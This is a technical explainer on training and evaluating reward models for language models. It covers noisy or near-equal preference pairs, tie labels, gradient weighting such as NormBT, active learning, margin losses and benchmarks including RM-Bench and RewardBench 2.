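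Wang and colleagues also split the training data into tenths by average gap and trained a reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. The other models did much better, though the one trained on the largest gaps wasn't the best. Its training loss fell quickly towards zero, which the researchers attribute to surface patterns in the text.

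Their remedies depend on the kind of pair:

- For labels that the ten models contradict, they reverse the label and train on the pair as usual.
- Label smoothing treats a label as slightly uncertain. With a smoothing value of 0.1, the target is a 90% preference for the chosen response, so the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2 and rises if the model becomes more confident. The researchers applied it to suspect labels, and found that it also helped on the pairs with the largest gaps.
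- An adaptive margin asks the reward model for a larger gap on pairs where the ten models already found a large one.

The reward models with reversed or smoothed labels performed more consistently across three validation sets: the original labels, GPT-4's labels, and the pairs on which the two agreed. The ordinary model reached higher accuracy on the original labels, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to noise. But only the original labels came from people. GPT-4 and the ten reward models might both tend to favour responses that the annotators did not, in which case reversing labels would remove a human preference from the data. This is plausible for HH-RLHF because it mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, which can favour opposite responses.

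Estimates for other datasets vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports the share of suspect labels in several public datasets, and the highest is close to 50%. If half of a dataset's labels were wrong at random, a reward model could learn nothing from them, so "suspect" probably includes many pairs that are merely ambiguous. The paper also points out that most methods for handling noisy labels assume a uniform error rate within each class, but errors in preference data are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts.

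### A simulation of ambiguous labels

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, controlled the amount of ambiguity in a simulation. They generated 16,384 training comparisons from a known reward function, with two possible actions in each situation. They then made between 10% and 80% of the comparisons ambiguous by redrawing the probability that one action is preferred from between 0.4 and 0.6. On a clean test set, they measured regret, the true reward lost by taking the action the trained model scores higher instead of the best one. As the share of ambiguous comparisons rose, regret increased and varied more from run to run.

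The simulation by Luo and colleagues is a better model of careless annotators than of close pairs. It changed the preference probabilities but left the true rewards alone, so an action that was better by 3 points could get a label that was almost a coin toss. In a real close pair, the label is unreliable because the responses are of similar quality, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

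The researchers see the result as support for filtering out ambiguous samples, but the experiment didn't test filtering. At the highest setting, only about 3,300 clear comparisons remained, and the shortage of good labels could account for much of the damage. The ambiguous labels didn't favour the wrong action on average. If the better action wins a clear comparison 95% of the time and 80% of such comparisons become coin tosses, it still wins 59% of the time overall, so a reward model with enough data could still learn the right order.

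Luo and colleagues also prove that a reward model's mistakes do less harm when the best action usually wins by a clear margin. Without any assumption about margins, their upper bound on regret grows with the cube root of the squared error in the estimated rewards. In the limiting case of a firm margin, it grows in proportion to the squared error itself, which is much smaller than its cube root when the error is small. The theorem applies to problems in which near-ties are rare, and deleting near-ties from a training set doesn't make them rare among the responses that a policy will write.

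### Labels that allow ties

Letting annotators call a tie could prevent some arbitrary labels. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a label of 1 if the first response is better, 0.75 if it is slightly better, 0.5 for a tie, 0.25 if it is slightly worse and 0 if it is worse. The training loss for a tie is the average of the losses for the two possible winners. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the reward model gives both responses the same score, and rises to 1.13 when the scores are 2 points apart.

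Suppose 80% of people would prefer response A if they had to choose. Forced choices produce labels of 1 and 0 with a variance of 0.16. If instead 60% of annotators choose A and 40% call a tie, scored as 0.5, the average label is still 0.8 but the variance is only 0.06. For a perfect tie, the variance could fall from 0.25 to zero, so close pairs benefit most. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, finer labels improved reward models' accuracy, and replacing some of the other pairs with ties also helped, with the total number of pairs unchanged.

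The method relies on labels that match the population on average. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Without that instruction, 75% may be wrong. In Khorasani and colleagues' test on HelpSteer3, the held-out annotator nearly always chose the response the other annotators had agreed on, even when the stated preference was weak.

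A reward model can also treat a tie as a third possible outcome. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that training with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss often gives tied videos clearly different scores, while a loss with a tie outcome brings their reward gaps close to zero. That loss uses a tie parameter of 5, which in the usual Rao-Kupper form of the model gives two equally good responses a two-thirds chance of a tie.

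Whether tied pairs are left out or given a label of 0.5 may matter less in other settings. *RENEW* (2026) compares the two options when training world models, which predict how an environment will change. Across three environments and two training methods, the differences were small and neither option was consistently better. In that paper, a tie means that two predictions have exactly the same error. Ties in human judgments are less exact, so the result may not carry over to them.

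Language models that label data don't reliably use the tie option. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to judge response pairs that most human annotators had called ties, and it still picked a winner for 43% of the pairs from MultiPref and 52% of those from HelpSteer2.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

A tie label doesn't help when annotators hold firm, opposing views. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators diverged, almost the same share as when they agreed, so its verdicts alone don't reveal the disagreement.

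Developers can preserve information about annotator disagreement by collecting several labels per pair and training on the proportions, so that four votes out of five become a label of 0.8. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds such labels for four public datasets. However, proportions alone may not be enough for a reward model to identify divisive pairs. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on the majority label in MultiPref, it gave its preferred response an average 79% chance of winning on pairs where annotators agreed and 80% where they diverged. Training on every annotator's label lowered these averages to 67% and 66%, so the model became less confident overall but still didn't distinguish the two kinds of pair.

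Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response, where a high variance can indicate that people will disagree about it. Given one divisive pair and one on which annotators agreed, this model identified the divisive pair 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. Both models predicted individual annotators' choices correctly about 66% of the time.

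Developers can also specify what the label is supposed to measure. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), mixing pairs that reflected opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant cues such as text formatting. Writing down the intended preference for each pair before labelling made language models' labels more accurate and let the developers keep conflicting pairs out of the training data. In the bad novel example, the developers could ask which response is more candid, and annotators who disagree about whether candour is wise could still give the same answer.

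## How a close pair changes the model during training

Even a correct label on a close pair helps little if training on it barely changes the reward model. The size of the change depends on how wrong the model's prediction is and how differently it represents the two texts.

### The two factors in the gradient

Training adjusts each parameter in proportion to the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. If $d$ is the reward gap, $r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$, the Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$ and its gradient is

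$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\,(1-\sigma(d))\;\nabla\,(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The first factor, $1-\sigma(d)$, is the probability the reward model assigns to the rejected response winning. It is 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, 0.45 when it scores 0.2 points higher, and 0.95 when it scores 3 points lower.

The second factor measures how far a small change in the parameters moves the two scores apart. It is simplest in the last layer, which computes a response's score as $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the response's representation and $w$ is a list of weights. The gradient of the score difference with respect to $w$ is $z = h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$, so the loss gradient for the last layer has length $(1-\sigma(d))\,\lVert z\rVert$.

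Suppose a reward model misranks two pairs by 0.5 points each, so the first factor in the gradient is 0.62 for both. One pair is a refusal and an answer whose representations are 20 units apart. The other is two nearly identical programs whose representations are 2 units apart. Multiplying by the distance gives a gradient of length 12.4 for the first pair and 1.2 for the second.

The effect on the reward gap differs even more between the two pairs. One training step adds a multiple of $(1-\sigma(d))\,z$ to the weights, and the gap is $w \cdot z$, so the gap changes in proportion to $\lVert z\rVert^2$. The programs are a tenth as far apart as the refusal and the answer, so their gap changes by a hundredth as much.

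A short distance also limits how confident the model can be, because the reward gap cannot exceed the length of $w$ times the length of $z$. If $w$ has length 0.2, the gap between the programs lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and the first factor stays between 0.40 and 0.60. The reward model can only become confident about which program is better if $w$ grows or the earlier layers move the programs' representations apart.

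Xie and colleagues extend the analysis to those earlier layers by assuming that texts with similar representations also respond similarly to a change in the parameters. The length of the whole gradient is then at most $(1-\sigma(d))\,k\,\lVert z\rVert$, where $k$ depends on the model. The assumption may not always hold, because two texts could have the same final representation yet respond differently to a change in an earlier layer.

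The measurements mostly support the assumption. For gemma-2b-it, the distance between two representations correlated at 0.93 with the full gradient of the score difference. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.93 during training. When Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly equal reward gaps, the gradient still grew with distance within each group. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs produced the smallest gradients on average.

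### Giving near-copy pairs more weight

Xie and colleagues' correction, NormBT, multiplies the loss for each pair by

$$\frac{\mu}{\lVert z\rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distance between paired responses and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A pair at half the average distance counts double, and one at twice the average counts half. After each batch, the new $\mu$ is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's average distance. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss by pushing representations apart just to shrink the weight.

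With this correction, the gradient for the last layer depends only on how wrong the prediction is. The resulting change in the pair's reward gap is now proportional to the distance $\lVert z\rVert$ instead of its square. The gap between the two programs above would change a tenth as much as the gap between the refusal and the answer.

Xie and colleagues trained both base models on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets. The last column of the table averages the changes in the three RewardBench categories other than reasoning.

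| Base model | Training data | Reasoning accuracy, ordinary loss | Reasoning accuracy, NormBT | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 0.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | +1.3 points |
| gemma-2b-it | Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | +0.9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | −1.0 points |

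NormBT raised reasoning accuracy by 5.3 points on average, while the other categories hardly changed overall. This fits the analysis, since the reasoning pairs are the closest together. On the RewardBench pairs that the two kinds of model ranked differently, NormBT's advantage was also largest at small distances. In one such pair, both responses are Go programs meant to find the largest prime factor of a number `n`. The correct program checks each candidate with `isPrime(j)`, but the other calls `isPrime(n)`. Since `n` is never prime in this task, the second program always returns 1. Only the model trained with NormBT ranked the two programs correctly.

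A repeat with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs gave a gain of 5.2 points on reasoning, with a reported error of 2.1, so the effect seems real but its size is uncertain. The ablations, which retrain gemma-2b-it with parts of the method changed, are harder to interpret. Capping the length of all gradients at 5.0 raised reasoning accuracy from 75.4% to 78.0%, about half of NormBT's gain, while a cap of 3.0 lowered it to 73.2%. The results for the 3.0 cap are identical in every category to those for layer normalisation, a different technique, which suggests a copying error.

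Without the running average, reasoning accuracy fell to 65.0%, well below the accuracy with the ordinary loss. Dividing by the raw distance also changes the overall size of the updates as the representations shift during training, so a poor learning rate may partly explain this result.

Xie and colleagues also used the gemma-2b-it reward models to pick the best of up to about 400 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model gave higher scores to the responses picked by the NormBT model than to those picked by models trained with the other losses. The researchers did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

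NormBT gives extra weight to every near-copy pair, including those in which neither response is better. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that such pairs are rare in their datasets, partly because they removed pairs with identical ratings. The method could do harm on a dataset like Code-Preference-Pairs, where some pairs contain programs that differ only in their comments. If the reward model represents the two programs in such a pair similarly, NormBT will strengthen the model's preference for commented code.

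### How much information a label contains

The size of an update doesn't show how useful it is, since a wrong label can also produce a large one. Statisticians measure how useful an observation is by its Fisher information. The more Fisher information a dataset contains about the weights, the more precisely one can estimate them.

Suppose the reward is linear, so the chance that an annotator picks the first of two responses is $p = \sigma(w \cdot z)$, with $z$ now the first representation minus the second. Let $y$ be 1 if the annotator picks the first response and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the log probability of the label is $(y-p)\,z$, which has the same two factors as before. Fisher information is the average of this gradient multiplied by its own transpose. Because $(y-p)^2$ averages $p(1-p)$, one label contributes

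$$p(1-p)\,zz^{\top}.$$

Because of the matrix $zz^{\top}$, the label gives information only about the direction in which the two responses differ. The amount of information along that direction is $p(1-p)\lVert z\rVert^2$.

Random errors reduce it. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels gets reversed regardless of content, the information from a pair with $p = 0.5$ shrinks by a factor of $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The table compares some hypothetical pairs:

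| Pair | $p$ | Distance | Labels reversed | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 1 | 0% | 0.048 |
| Equal quality, equally different texts | 0.50 | 1 | 0% | 0.250 |
| Equal quality, half the distance | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.063 |
| Equal quality, a tenth of the distance | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0% | 0.0025 |
| Equal quality, noisy labels | 0.50 | 1 | 40% | 0.010 |
| Easy, some noise | 0.95 | 1 | 10% | 0.012 |

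When both pairs have the same distance, a label on a close pair whose responses are equally good contains about five times as much information as a label on the easy pair. Halving the close pair's distance divides its information by four, which removes most of the advantage. At a tenth of the distance, 19 labels on the close pair would match one on the easy pair. Reversing 40% of the labels cuts the factor $p(1-p)$ for the close pair from 0.25 to 0.01.

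A pair with $p = 0.5$ is more informative than a noise-free pair with $p = 0.95$ when

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\frac{\lVert z_{\text{close}}\rVert}{\lVert z_{\text{easy}}\rVert} > 0.44.$$

If the responses in the two pairs are equally far apart, the close pair moves the model further in the right direction on average than the easy pair does, as long as fewer than 28% of the close pair's labels are reversed. With 20% reversed, the close pair's responses must be at least 73% as far apart as the easy pair's for it to keep this advantage.

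This comparison favors easy pairs, because even a little label noise destroys most of their information. When one response should win 95% of the time, its rare losses show how large its advantage is, and a few random errors obscure them. Reversing 10% of all labels cuts the information in the easy pair by three quarters but that in the close pair by only a third. Easy pairs are therefore more informative only if the close pairs have extra errors or very similar representations. An even split among annotators is not itself evidence of extra errors, since it is also what we would expect from accurate labels when $p = 0.5$. GPT-4 agrees with about half of the labels on the closest pairs in HH-RLHF, which could be due to extra errors or to evenly matched responses.

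The formula also applies only when an estimate is already close to the truth, and it uses the true value of $p$, which developers don't know. If tests always favour the original program over a buggy copy, the true $p$ is nearly 1 and another label would add little to a good reward model, but it could still correct one that puts $p$ at 0.5.

The direction of $z$ matters as much as its length. Suppose a dataset contains 100 units of information about how much people value detail and 1 unit about how much they value a correct loop. A label that adds 1 unit about detail increases the first total by 1%, while a near-copy pair that adds a quarter of a unit about loops increases the second by 25%. If no other pairs add information about loops, the near-copy pair is worth including despite its small distance.

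### Choosing pairs to label

Active learning uses the current reward model to decide which pairs to label next. One approach, D-optimal design, picks pairs to maximise the determinant of the total information matrix. In the example above, the determinant is the product of the two totals, 100. The label about detail would raise it to 101, and the one about loops would raise it to 125.

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compared eight ways of picking pairs. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and labeled the pairs with a gold reward model. They trained a small neural network to predict rewards from a language model's fixed representations, and tested this setup with three language models. In each round, they used the selection method to pick between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, then retrained the network.

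D-optimal design worked best, both at ranking 500 responses to a test prompt and at finding a good one among them. It beat entropy sampling, which picks the closest pairs (those with $p$ nearest 0.5), and a rule that picks the easiest pairs (those with the largest predicted reward gaps). Small batches with frequent retraining also helped.

Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts improved every method, and entropy sampling improved the most. The information formula may explain why. Entropy sampling does not account for the distance between responses, so it may use labels on near-copies. Responses to different prompts can be close in quality even when their texts have little in common.

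Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design also wastes labels. If the reward model only needs to put each pair in the right order, it doesn't need a precise estimate for a pair whose winner is already clear. Their method calculates a range of plausible reward gaps for each pair and picks the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{uncertainty} - \lvert\text{estimated reward gap}\rvert,$$

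where the uncertainty is half the width of the range. If the estimated gap is 2 and the uncertainty is 1.5, the gap is almost certainly positive and the value is −0.5. A pair with an estimated gap of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.4 scores 0.3 and comes first, though its range is much narrower.

Zhao and Jun prove that their method can save many labels. Suppose there are $n$ pairs, labelling one gives no information about the others, and all have a true gap of 1 except one with a small gap $g$. A method that always picks the most uncertain pair needs on the order of $n/g^2$ labels, because it keeps labelling every pair until the hardest one is settled. Zhao and Jun's method needs on the order of $n + 1/g^2$. With 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, their method needs 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

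Zhao and Jun's method was more accurate than five alternatives over 50 runs on Anthropic's human-labelled data, using a linear reward on fixed representations from a 2-billion-parameter model. D-optimal design did well early but then stopped improving. Picking the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps started slowly but eventually did about as well as Zhao and Jun's method. When the trained reward models chose among eight responses to a prompt, two larger reward models favoured the choices made with Zhao and Jun's method, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

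Zhao and Jun simulated a case where picking only the closest pairs works badly. They created 60 easy pairs with a distance of 1 and 40 hard pairs with a distance of 0.15, and all the hard pairs differed along nearly the same direction. A label on a hard pair therefore gave less than a thirtieth of the information of a label on an easy one. Picking the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps used most of the labels on hard pairs and left many easy ones unsettled. It did much worse than every other method, including random choice.

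*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses D-optimal design to choose a pair and an annotator together. It models differences between annotators by giving each one a rationality $\beta$, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. At $p = 0.5$, a label from an annotator with twice the rationality contains four times the information, so the most rational annotators are most valuable on close pairs.

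Shen and colleagues kept the language model fixed, as did Zhao and Jun, so training could not move the representations of near-copies apart. Training the full reward model can move them apart, so a pair that contains little information at the start may contain more later.

### Margin losses

Annotators can also say how much better a response is. For Llama 2, which it released in 2023, Meta asked annotators whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or they were unsure). It then subtracted a margin $m$ from the reward gap in the loss:

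$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m).$$

With a margin $m$, the first factor in the gradient becomes $1-\sigma(d-m)$, where $d$ is the reward gap. At a reward gap of 3, this factor is 0.05 without a margin and 0.50 with a margin of 3. The loss therefore keeps pushing apart responses that annotators found very different. Pairs in the closest category have no margin, so at a given reward gap their updates are the same as before, but those updates make up a smaller share of the total.

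Meta tested two sets of margins on its helpfulness reward model. The table shows pairwise accuracy by the annotators' rating:

| Margins, from widest gap to closest | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

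The margins helped most on the easiest pairs. With the larger margins, accuracy on the closest pairs was 0.2 points lower than without margins, a difference that could easily be chance. The margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes. Meta flagged this as a possible problem for reinforcement learning, which can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards.

Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A plausible reason is that a rating mostly adds information about how far apart two scores should be, and the reward model can learn much of that from the pattern of wins and losses in a large dataset. Lambert notes that using preference strength has not become standard practice.

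Language models can supply the ratings instead. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 rate pairs from HH-RLHF in the same four categories. Training with the resulting margins raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% on the dataset's test set, and from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had annotated.

Qin and colleagues also propose a margin that needs no ratings and has nearly the opposite effect to Meta's. The margin equals the average reward gap in the batch and applies only to pairs whose gap is below that average. If the average gap is 1, the margin raises the first factor for a pair with a gap of 0.2 from 0.45 to 0.69. Training then concentrates on the pairs that the reward model separates least, but these include mislabelled pairs, because their gaps tend to be negative.

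In Xie and colleagues' experiments with Unified-Feedback, adding the rating difference as a margin lowered reasoning accuracy by 2.4 points for gemma-2b-it and 1.7 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This fits the idea that margins shift training away from near-copies. But multiplying the loss by the rating difference also favours easy pairs, and it raised reasoning accuracy by 2.7 and 1.1 points. Xie and colleagues suspect that noisy ratings caused the drops in accuracy. Adding NormBT improved reasoning accuracy with either use of the ratings, by 4.0 and 2.7 points.

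### Pairs that a model judges correctly some of the time

Chen and colleagues also had to choose which pairs to use when they trained RightDiff, their generative reward model that sorts the differences between two responses before choosing the better one. They first fine-tuned it on 50,000 worked examples. They then had it judge each remaining pair eight times, kept the pairs it judged correctly between two and six times, and drew 5,000 of them for reinforcement learning.

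This choice suits the training algorithm. For each pair, the model writes eight judgements, and the update depends on how each judgement's reward compares with the average of the eight. If all eight earn the same reward, the pair has no effect. If the reward depended only on naming the right winner, pairs that the model always gets right or always gets wrong would have no effect, much as $p(1-p)$ falls to zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. The lower limit probably also removes some mislabelled pairs, since a good judge would consistently disagree with their labels.

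But RightDiff's reward also depends on how much of the reference list a correct judgement matches. Eight correct judgements can therefore earn eight different rewards, so a pair that the model always gets right can still be useful. This weakens the case for leaving out easy pairs.

Eight judgements also give only a rough estimate of a pair's difficulty. A pair that the model gets right 90% of the time has a 19% chance of receiving two to six correct judgements out of eight, compared with 93% for a pair it gets right half the time. If the 90% pairs are five times as common, the selected pool will contain about equal numbers of each kind.

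Chen and colleagues' ablations on the 8-billion-parameter model change the reward. In the last column, a lower figure is better:

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right winner without the right evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Reward for the right winner only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Rewards for winner and evidence added together | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% |
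| No limit on the number of differences and criteria | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% |
| One vague claim can match several references | 85.5% | 74.5% | 9.4% |
| Full method | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

When the reward depended only on the winner, accuracy on RM-Bench fell by 1.7 points during reinforcement learning, and the model reached nearly twice as many correct verdicts without the right evidence. On a separate test built from HelpSteer3, the same reward raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%, but the model found only 54% of the humans' main reasons, down from 68%. The full method raised accuracy to 77.7% and the share of reasons found to 80%.

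Training on pairs of medium difficulty was therefore not enough to make the model rely on the right differences. The ablations don't isolate the effect of choosing those pairs, because none of them changes the selection. Isolating it would require a run with the full reward on 5,000 pairs drawn at random from the same data, which Chen and colleagues don't report.

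## Measuring whether a reward model can separate near-equal responses

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which a reward model scores the chosen response higher. It depends heavily on how far apart the responses in the test are. Meta published a breakdown for Llama 2 in 2023, using the four ratings its annotators gave. It had trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, and it tested both on both kinds of pair:

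| Reward model | Test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |

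Accuracy falls towards 50% in every row as the responses get closer. The helpfulness model beats the safety model by 16 points on the helpfulness pairs with the widest gaps, but by only 2.5 points on the closest pairs. The closest pairs therefore barely distinguish a reward model that has learned helpfulness from one that has learned something else.

### How wrong labels limit the score

Some of that drop comes from the labels. Suppose 60% of the labels on a set of close pairs are correct, the reward model picks the better response 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the annotators'. The model matches the label when both are right (54% of the time) or both are wrong (4%), so its measured accuracy is 58%. A perfect reward model would score 60%, only ten points more than random guessing.

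If $q$ is the share of correct labels and $a$ is the model's true accuracy, the measured accuracy is

$$m = qa + (1-q)(1-a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{m-(1-q)}{2q-1}.$$

The safety model's measured accuracy of 55.3% on the closest pairs could mean a true accuracy of 63% if 70% of the labels are correct, 77% if 60% are, or 94% if 56% are. Meta reported that its annotators agreed less on similar responses, but nobody knows how many of those labels were correct. Sampling error adds a margin of about 3 points to measured accuracy with 1,000 test pairs, which is equivalent to about 15 points in true accuracy if 60% of the labels are correct.

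The formula also assumes that the model and the annotators don't share their mistakes. If both prefer longer responses, the model can score well above 60% by reproducing the annotators' errors.

A test with known answers avoids most of this. When a program's behaviour or a reference solution determines the label, $q$ is close to 1 and measured accuracy is close to true accuracy. But such tests only cover questions whose answers someone can check, and the two responses usually differ greatly in quality even when their text is nearly identical. The tests therefore measure whether a reward model can detect a small difference in text, and are much less informative about whether it can choose between two decent essays.

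### How RM-Bench separates content from style

Older tests often paired a strong model's response with a weak model's, so a reward model could pass by recognising the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that shortcut by using GPT-4o to write most of the responses on both sides.

For the chat section, GPT-4o answers a factual question. The researchers then have it insert a factual error into the answer, using a long prompt of examples to keep it from refusing. Human annotators check that the original is right and the altered version is wrong, and the researchers drop any question that fails the check.

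Only the chat section has inserted errors. In maths and code, GPT-4o attempts each problem several times, and the researchers keep one correct and one incorrect attempt. The safety section includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. For these, the rejected response is a refusal from GPT-4o, which was told to be overcautious. For harmful requests, the chosen response is GPT-4o's refusal and the rejected one comes from an uncensored version of Llama, so this part still compares two different models. The test has 529 prompts for maths, 441 for safety, 228 for code and 129 for chat.

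GPT-4o usually writes long answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. The researchers have it strip out the formatting to make a plain version, then summarise that to make a concise one. Each prompt now has three chosen and three rejected responses, which gives nine comparisons:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
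| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In RM-Bench, a comparison is "hard" when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The two answers are no closer in quality than in the other comparisons, since all nine use the same right and wrong answers in different styles. The normal comparisons, in which the styles match, best measure whether a reward model can detect the error itself.

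In one example from the paper, the correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored them 4.48 and 4.47. Pairwise accuracy counts this as a success, though the gap is only 0.01. When a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics was added to the wrong answer, its score rose to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

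A reward model whose scores depended only on how elaborate a response's style was would get 100% of easy comparisons right, 0% of hard ones and about 50% of normal ones. Most reward models in 2024 tended towards this pattern. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard maths comparisons, it scored 28.4%.

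SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, which suggests the opposite bias, towards short answers. It had the best hard accuracy of the top 20 models, but its normal accuracy was 7 points below Skywork's. A high hard score is therefore good evidence of attention to content only if the easy and normal scores are also high.

The best model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* meets that standard. It has 8 billion parameters and scores 97.6% on easy comparisons, 96.9% on normal and 93.5% on hard, for an average of 96.0%, compared with 76.1% for RightDiff. Some of RM-Bench's prompts may have appeared in the training data, because the Skywork developers trained on tens of millions of public preference pairs and RM-Bench takes its prompts from public test sets.

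Newer reward models trained on older data still show the bias. The baseline in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, scored 87.6% on easy comparisons and 42.4% on hard ones.

### Wrong answers that look right

RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models, has an ordinary chat section and a section called Chat-Hard. Chat-Hard contains trick questions in which the rejected response may read well but fail to follow the instruction. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* reports that InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 99.2% on ordinary chat and 69.5% on Chat-Hard.

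Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest Chat-Hard score in that comparison, 91.4%, but averaged only 67.3% on RM-Bench. JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B had the lowest Chat-Hard score, 60.5%, but averaged 74.4% on RM-Bench. Recognizing that a fluent answer misses the point seems to be a different skill from finding a mistake in it, so a model that scores well on a single "hard" test can still be weak at one of them.

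JudgeBench uses difficult questions about general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. *FastGuide* (2026) explains that the same model writes both answers to a question, one objectively correct and the other plausible but wrong. A judge has to know the correct answer or work it out to choose reliably.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, chose correctly on 74.8% of pairs with low reasoning effort and 86.2% with high effort. Its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning questions but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge questions, apparently because more reasoning doesn't supply missing facts. The best Skywork model, which scores responses without writing out any reasoning, reached 79.9% on knowledge questions and 83.4% overall.

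Outside evidence can also make a judge more accurate. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a library of criteria, checklists and tools to consult. Its accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 80.8% to 82.1%, and to 89.7% when they added resources specific to each question. Putting the same kind of question-specific material directly into the prompt raised JudgeBench accuracy to 86.6% but cut RM-Bench accuracy from 89.8% to 74.9%.

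### RewardBench 2 and equally good answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by adding more wrong answers. In five of the test's six sections, a reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the chance that a reward model has trained on them.

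The sections use different methods to determine which responses are correct. In the instruction-following section, the prompt includes a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u", and a program checks which responses comply. The maths section uses majority voting, then a manual check of every item. For factual accuracy, two language models must agree on whether a response is accurate, so some labels are probably wrong. In the Focus section, a successor to Chat-Hard, a model answers a slightly altered version of the prompt, which produces a competent response to the wrong question.

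Scores from this format aren't comparable with pairwise accuracy. A reward model that ranks the correct answer above each wrong answer 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each item into three separate pairs, so its figures will be higher than the official ones for the same reward model.

The sixth section, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of its score depends on whether every correct answer beats every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.6, violet 3.6 and brown 3.4. All three correct answers score above brown, but red is 1.4 points above violet, while violet is only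 0.2 above brown. A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward from switching from violet to red than from switching from brown to violet.

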